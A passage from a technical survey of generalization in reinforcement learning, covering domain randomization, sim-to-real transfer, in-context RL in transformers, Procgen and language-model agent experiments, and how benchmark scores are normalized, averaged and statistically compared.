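where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and E averages over ξ.

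They prove that, as the data grow, the Gaussian shrinks to a single point at the real system's parameters. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The transition probabilities have bounded densities and vary continuously with ξ.
- The search for the mean and covariance covers a bounded region.
- Every Gaussian in that region gives every recorded transition a probability density above some fixed positive number.
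- No other Gaussian reproduces the real transition probabilities in the recorded situations.

The last assumption fails if, for example, the load's mass is one of the parameters but the robot never lifted a load during recording. The fit then converges only to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. The theorems give no rate of convergence, so an engineer can't use them to work out how much data is enough.

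Fitting the distribution D well improves the bounds of Chen and colleagues. With m simulators, the factor m appears because a uniform D assigns probability 1/m to the real system. If the fitted distribution assigns it probability α, the factor becomes 1/α. In the example with ten warehouses and 100 million steps, α = 1/2 reduces the bound on the loss from 14% to about 3%.

With unlimited data, the fitted distribution concentrates on one point, so no randomization remains and the method becomes certainty equivalence. The theorems therefore don't show how wide the distribution should be when data are limited. The objective averages over ξ separately for each transition, as if the robot's mass could change at every step, so the fitted width doesn't measure uncertainty about a fixed mass. Fickinger and colleagues warn that the width can shrink to almost zero while the mean is still wrong, and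 they add a bonus for wider distributions.

They tested the bonus on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses, the largest of which was 167 kg. The bonus reduced the error in the estimated masses from 6.2 kg to 1.4 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.3 kg to 2.3 kg with 40. With the bonus, the error was larger for 40 trajectories than for 20, which suggests that chance played a large part. The test did not measure how well a policy trained with the estimated masses performs.

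### When no simulator matches the real system

The guarantees so far require the real system to be in the range or very close to it. In the one-dimensional example, the controller averaged over 0.96 to 1.06 is still stable slightly beyond the range, but its cost rises quickly. The cost is 324 at a = 1.07, where the optimum is 152, and 1,933 at a = 1.08, where the optimum is 173. From a = 1.082 it is infinite. Widening the range would prevent this but raise the cost in every ordinary case. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical and randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty.

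In a finite-horizon MDP, the loss can't be infinite. Fickinger and colleagues bound the additional gap by 2H²Δ, where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real transition probabilities and those of the fitted model. (The theorem states 4H²Δ, but its proof gives 2H²Δ.) This is the simulation lemma again. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of 10. The theorem treats training as if it took place in one environment with averaged transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover a policy that uses memory to identify its simulator.

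Even a tiny mismatch between the simulator and reality can matter if the robot must respect a strict safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, but the action with the highest reward stays within the limit in all the simulators and exceeds it in reality. Domain randomization chooses that action whatever the distribution over simulators.

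Real data can help even when no setting of the simulator's parameters matches the real dynamics. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites AdaptSim, a method whose developers argue that, in this case, choosing parameters that lead to good task performance can be better than trying to match the dynamics exactly.

In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the simulator to learn how to explore rather than how to solve the task. They assume that the real transition probabilities differ from the simulator's by at most a fixed amount in total variation at every state and action, and that both systems are low-rank MDPs. A policy transferred directly can't reliably get its loss below the order of that mismatch. They therefore train a set of policies that together reach every direction of the simulator's feature space, run them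 on the real system with some random actions, and learn the task from the resulting data. Under their conditions, this takes a polynomial number of real samples, whereas direct transfer or simple random exploration without a simulator can take exponentially many. This works because collecting useful data requires less precision than solving the task. For example, a robot that has to push a puck to a target learns something whenever it touches the puck. On a real robot arm, the method solved the puck task in all six trials, while direct transfer failed in all six.

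## Experiments and benchmark scores averaged over environments

Many of the bounds above require more episodes than anyone could run. Researchers can measure how many an algorithm needs by building environments that satisfy a theorem's assumptions and counting the episodes it takes to learn. In benchmarks such as video games, nobody can check the assumptions and nobody knows the best possible score, so results there are less useful for testing theorems but closer to how people use reinforcement learning.

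### Learned features in a combination lock

Agarwal and colleagues tested REPTRANSFER, their algorithm for reusing features from source environments, on a combination lock with 25 steps. One wrong action at any step makes the reward unreachable. Even with only two actions per step, random play would open the lock about once in 34 million episodes. The agent also sees only complex observations generated by the lock's state, so it has to learn which observations come from the same state.

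In the first experiment, five source locks had different dynamics but the same kinds of observation, and each step of the target lock copied the dynamics of a randomly chosen source. In the second, all the locks had the same dynamics, but no two sources shared any observations, and the target mixed the observations of all five. This setup resembles the earlier example of dark and bright warehouses. An agent counted as having solved the target once it earned the maximum return in five consecutive rounds of 50 test episodes. The table gives the average number of target episodes over five random seeds.

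| Method | Same observations in all sources | Different observations in each source |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| REPTRANSFER, with simulators of the sources | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| REPTRANSFER, with ordinary source episodes | 8,006 | Not solved |
| Features from the best single source | Not solved | Not solved |
| Learning the target from scratch | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Without simulators, REPTRANSFER failed in a setting where, by the theorem, it can fail. Features learned from a single source failed because two states with identical dynamics in that source can get the same features, even if they behave differently in the target.

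Learning from scratch took 23 times as many target episodes as REPTRANSFER in the first experiment and 11 times as many in the second. The first ratio is very uncertain because the from-scratch figure had a standard deviation of 147,600 across only five seeds. In the second experiment the standard deviation was 14,500, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 13 for the ratio. Neither ratio includes the experience that REPTRANSFER used in the sources.

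REPTRANSFER needed only 6% to 11% more target episodes with its learned features than an agent given the true features. The theoretical bound on the number of target episodes grows with the square of ᾱ, which measures how large the coefficients must be to express the target in terms of the sources. In both experiments the target was a weighted average of the sources, so ᾱ was 1. The results therefore support the bound in its easiest case, but the experiments did not test how the number of episodes grows for targets far from the sources.

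The measured episode counts are much smaller than the bound. For values of at most 1, the rate with known features is d³H²/ε². The smallest possible lock has two states and two actions, so d = 4. The rate then gives 4 million episodes at ε = 0.1, whereas the agent with the true features needed about 7,000.

### Simulated tasks with low-rank rewards

Guo and Moothedath tested their algorithm on 100 simulated tasks with 1,000 states, ten actions, 100 known features and two underlying rewards. To imitate badly designed features, they gave a random half of the actions in each state the same feature vector.

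An agent that explores at random then uses about half its data on that one vector, and in the simulation it estimated the rewards poorly. The algorithm's exploration policy led to much better estimates. They conclude that the quality of the data limits representation learning more than the estimation method does. Their method also did better than a different estimator that used the same exploration policy, and had lower regret than Thompson sampling applied to each task separately.

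That last comparison is weak evidence that sharing helps, because none of the three competing methods used the noiseless rewards to solve for each task's weights directly.

Guo and Moothedath also tested their algorithm on a 5 × 5 maze with five tasks, each with its goal in a different diagonal cell and rewards based on the distance to the goal. The algorithm learned the rewards accurately. But the theorem assumes that the rank is at most half the number of tasks, or two here. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, at least four of the five reward functions are linearly independent, so the tasks share almost no structure. The experiment shows that the method can work outside its assumptions, but it can't show a benefit from a shared representation.

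### Do transformers sample from the posterior?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can adapt to a new environment without any change to its weights (in-context reinforcement learning). During pretraining, it receives records of actions and rewards from many environments drawn from D and learns to predict each environment's best action. In a new environment, it takes the record of its actions and rewards so far as input and chooses its next action according to the probabilities it predicts.

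If pretraining were perfect, the transformer's predicted probability for each action would equal the posterior probability that the action is optimal. The transformer would then carry out posterior sampling, and regret bounds such as Goo and Hong's would apply. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether this happens in practice on bandit problems, using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants that also predict rewards.

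A posterior sampler's action probabilities don't depend on the order of past plays. If a machine has paid three times in five plays, the posterior is the same whichever three they were. In their first test, Chen, Du and colleagues therefore sorted each record by reward and checked whether the action probabilities changed. For rewards with Gaussian noise, they also replaced each machine's rewards with other numbers that had the same average, which shouldn't change a posterior sampler's probabilities either.

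The second test checks whether the agent's current beliefs equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. For example, if it now chooses the first machine with probability 60% and expects further plays to move this to either 80% or 40%, the two outcomes must be equally likely. Each variant generated its own future actions and rewards, and the resulting probabilities were averaged.

The original transformer failed every version of the first test, with p-values below 0.001. The variants also failed every version of the first test and passed only two of the many versions of the second. Redesigning the network so that order can't affect it solved the sorting problem but not the others.

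Even so, one variant had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling with Gaussian rewards. So low regret is not evidence that a transformer samples from the posterior, and the theory of posterior sampling doesn't explain why this transformer does well. The p-values don't measure how large the deviations are, since a test with 5,000 samples can detect very small ones. All the problems had a single state, so it is still an open question whether the same holds in full MDPs.

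### Held-out levels in video games

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each level is an environment, and a game's level generator defines D. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on other levels. They trained every agent for 200 million timesteps with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small updates.

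In almost all games, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. This agrees with the direction of the earlier bound, under which 100 times as many environments reduce the generalization error by a factor of ten. But the bound requires far more environments, about 100 million for a network with a million parameters at ε = 0.1.

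The bounds on experience per environment are even further from practice. Agents trained on 100,000 levels got only 2,000 steps on each, compared with 2 million for agents trained on 100 levels, yet they played new levels better. Unlike OMERM, PPO can apply what it learned on one level to the next, because it uses one network for all of them.

In many games, the score on the training levels also rose once the number of levels passed a certain point. With a perfect optimizer, this score would fall on average as the number of levels grew, because one policy would have to fit more of them. PPO must therefore have been well below the best possible training score when it trained on few levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which varied levels help the agent learn skills that it needs on other levels.

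The difference between training and test scores corresponds to only one of the three terms in Ye and colleagues' split, a generalization term, and doesn't measure how far the agent is from the best policy for its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues note that some gaps in Procgen are small only because the agent plays badly on both the training and test levels.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in older Atari benchmarks, where an agent has to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became good at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

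In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues used Procgen to test their idea that an agent should act more randomly where it is uncertain. They trained four policies, each on its own random resample of the same 200 levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if three policies choose left with probability 0.9 and one chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Averaging the four policies would give left a probability of 0.7.

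Over five seeds, the combined policy did better than PPO on new levels in three of four games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy. The combined policy avoided this decline. Without the penalty the ensemble gained less, and averaging the probabilities instead of taking the highest also gave worse test scores. These results support the view that generalization from few environments is partly a problem of acting under uncertainty, though they come from only four games, chosen for their large generalization gaps.

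### Newer tests on unseen environments

In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers on other agents' learning histories so that the transformers would improve from episode to episode in a new task. Their method adds a prediction of future reward to the record the transformer reads. They tested it on Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with 20 unseen tasks of each type.

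On one type of task, their transformer had an average return of 0.945, compared with 0.929 for the same approach without reward predictions. The standard deviations across the 20 tasks were 0.015 and 0.067. The larger spread suggests that the two methods may differ mainly in how often they fail badly, rather than by a small amount on every task. For example, if the version without reward predictions had earned 0.944 on 19 tasks and 0.644 on the other, it would have almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation.

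*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose dynamics vary. PPO overfitted to a few training environments and scored much lower in new ones. The paper's method adds a larger set of validation environments, but receives only the learner's total score in each, which it uses to adjust the reward function for training. It did about as well in new environments as domain randomization, which trained with full access to both sets. At least in these control tasks, the additional environments helped even though the method used only total scores from them.

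### Language-model agents

For language-model agents, "more environments" can mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more trajectories in a fixed benchmark, which adds episodes; adding tasks under the same rules, which adds environments of the same kind; and building new worlds with different rules, which widens the distribution D.

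*Agent World Model* (2026) takes the third approach, using programs with databases as synthetic environments. Training agents on only 10 of these environments severely reduced their performance on outside benchmarks, probably because of overfitting. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 improved performance further. The pattern resembles Procgen's but appears with far fewer environments, possibly because language models have already learned a lot before this training begins. The theorems about a single D don't cover this result because the benchmarks came from other developers and were not random draws from the training distribution.

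*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn about an environment while working in it. In one of the games, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. Four buttons move it up, down, left and right, but the agent doesn't know at first which button does what, and this differs between environments. The agent plays four different maps on which the buttons work the same way, and writes itself notes after each.

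Before training, an 8-billion-parameter language model solved 18% of first maps and 28% of fourth maps. After training, it solved 45% of first maps and 76% of fourth maps. Knowledge from the earlier maps raised the success rate by 10 percentage points before training and by 31 afterwards. A single average over all four maps would not show this difference.

Chen, Shi and colleagues repeated this with a 27-billion-parameter model and three simulated problems from science and engineering. In one of them, finding low-cost routes across a grid, the untrained model did worse on later tasks than on the first, so its notes and the partly revealed map hurt its performance overall. After training, the model did about as well as Qwen3.8-Max on all three problems. But the researchers ran Qwen3.8-Max at its low reasoning setting to avoid very long answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the two models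 are equally capable in general.

### A task mix that makes context seem unimportant

The same paper explains how an uneven mix of training environments can lead an agent to ignore which environment it is in. Suppose there are two environments and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and action 2 gives the reverse. The agent sees these rewards before it acts, so it could get 0.6 every time. If the first environment occurs 80% of the time, always taking action 1 gives an average of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5, so the agent can get most of the possible improvement while ignoring which environment it is in.

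In the model, each action's score depends on its payoff and on a fixed preference for that action. Training adjusts the weight on each by policy gradient, which makes actions that earned more reward more likely. By the formulas, with the 80:20 mix, the preference for action 1 initially rises by 0.076 per unit of training time in the first environment and by 0.074 in the second, where action 1 is wrong. The two contexts look similar, so most of what the policy learns in the common one carries over to the rare one. With an equal mix, the effects that carry over cancel, and the preference for the correct action grows in both environments, but by only 0.001 per unit of time.

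In simulations with the 80:20 mix, the policy still took action 1 in both environments after 800,000 updates. With unlimited training it would learn to use the context, but a small penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, can make the failure permanent. With this penalty, policies got stuck when one environment made up 70% or more of the mix, but learned to use the context at 60%.

Always taking action 1 loses only 0.04 on average compared with each environment's optimum, so it would pass a test with ε = 0.05. But in the rare environment it loses 0.2, a third of what it could earn. On an equal mix it earns 0.5, the same as choosing at random, so testing on a different mix from the one used in training reveals a failure that testing on the same mix would miss. This model has two actions and one step, and it doesn't show how often larger systems fail in this way, but it does give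 a reason to balance the training environments, as in the button game, where every arrangement of the buttons is equally likely.

### What a score of 1 means

Benchmark scores usually involve two averages. In Procgen, for example, scores are averaged over levels drawn from a distribution within each game, then over a fixed list of 16 games. Averaging across games requires a common scale, because one game may award thousands of points and another only a few.

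For Atari games, researchers usually rescale scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. If a random player scores 10 points and a human 110, an agent with 50 points gets a rescaled score of (50 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.4. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues instead use constants close to the lowest and highest possible returns. Other researchers compare the agent on each game with a specialist trained only on that game.

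All of these references are substitutes for the unknown optimum. A human score is easy to interpret, but an agent can score many times higher, so an agent with a score of 1 may still have room to improve. Normalizing by a specialist's score comes closer to measuring suboptimality in instance, but the result depends on how well the specialist learned.

### Three tasks and two winners

The choice of average matters too. The mean can depend mostly on one very high score. The median is unaffected by how badly an agent does on almost half of the tasks. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all training runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target score, usually 1, so lower is better. Scores above the target count the same as scores at the target.

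Suppose agents A and B each train four times on three tasks, and neither agent's score on a given task varies between runs. The first two columns of numbers use a human as the reference for every task. The last two replace the human on the third task with a specialist that scores five times as high.

| Measure | A, human reference | B, human reference | A, specialist on task 3 | B, specialist on task 3 |
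|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the tasks | 0.2, 0.6, 5.0 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.18 |
| Mean | 1.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| IQM | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Optimality gap | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Share of runs below 1 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

With the human reference, A wins on the mean and the IQM, and B wins on the median and the optimality gap. With the specialist reference, B wins on the IQM and A on the optimality gap, although both agents play as before. The IQM protects less against extreme scores here than it would in a larger benchmark. In a benchmark of 26 games, one outlier game makes up 4% of the runs, and the IQM discards all of them when it drops the top and bottom quarters. Here there are only three tasks, so an outlier task makes up a third of the runs and some of its scores remain.

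The last row matters because *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) defines the optimality gap as the proportion of runs below the threshold. By that definition, A does better with either reference. If the reference on each task were the true optimum, the average shortfall would be the suboptimality in instance, scaled by each task's optimum, but the proportion of runs below the optimum would not measure this suboptimality.

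### The number of training runs

Scores also vary because training is random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples of these runs, as if they had done only three or five, and recalculated the median score for each sample.

The medians varied so much that small samples could reverse the ranking of algorithms. For example, the full data suggest that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, the opposite of what the published scores implied. Small samples also bias the median. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by more than a third of SPR's mean advantage over one of its competitors.

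The uncertainty in the median score became small only with 50 to 100 runs. Reliably detecting that one algorithm was 25% better than another took 25 runs with the median, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed fewer runs. Most research uses three to ten runs, because five runs on more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each game, recalculates the overall score and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game. They also reflect only the variation between runs on this particular list of games, since resampling never changes the list. An interval for a new environment from D would also have to include the variation between environments.

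The same study found that some authors report the highest score during training and others report the score at the end. On the Atari benchmark, this choice changed scores by more than the algorithms really differed.

Practice has improved only partly since then. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* uses the IQM with bootstrap intervals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report standard deviations across tasks, which help reveal failures but don't show how much the result would change with a new training run. In the experiments with the 27-billion-parameter model, the curves for each domain come from a single training run.

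### Theoretical quantities without measurements

The theorems depend on quantities that benchmark studies don't report. No one has calculated C(D), the number of environments that cover most of the probability, for Procgen's level generators, or ᾱ for the outside benchmarks of a language-model agent. For neural networks, only loose upper bounds on the covering number are known. Without these values, experiments can show that more environments help but not that the improvement follows the predicted rate.

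The theory's three benchmark values are also missing. They are the values of the best memoryless policy, the Bayes-optimal policy and a separate optimal policy for each environment. One could estimate the third in Procgen by training a specialist on each level. If each specialist trained for 24 GPU-hours, as is usual for Cobbe and colleagues, 500 levels of one game would take 12,000 GPU-hours, and the specialists might still fall short of the optimum. Without that estimate, nobody can separate an agent's avoidable loss from its irreducible regret.

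The button game has only 24 possible button arrangements, so for small maps one could compute how often a Bayes-optimal agent would solve the first map. Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute the trained model's limited success on that map (45%) to information missing at the start. The calculation would show how much of the 55% failure rate is unavoidable.
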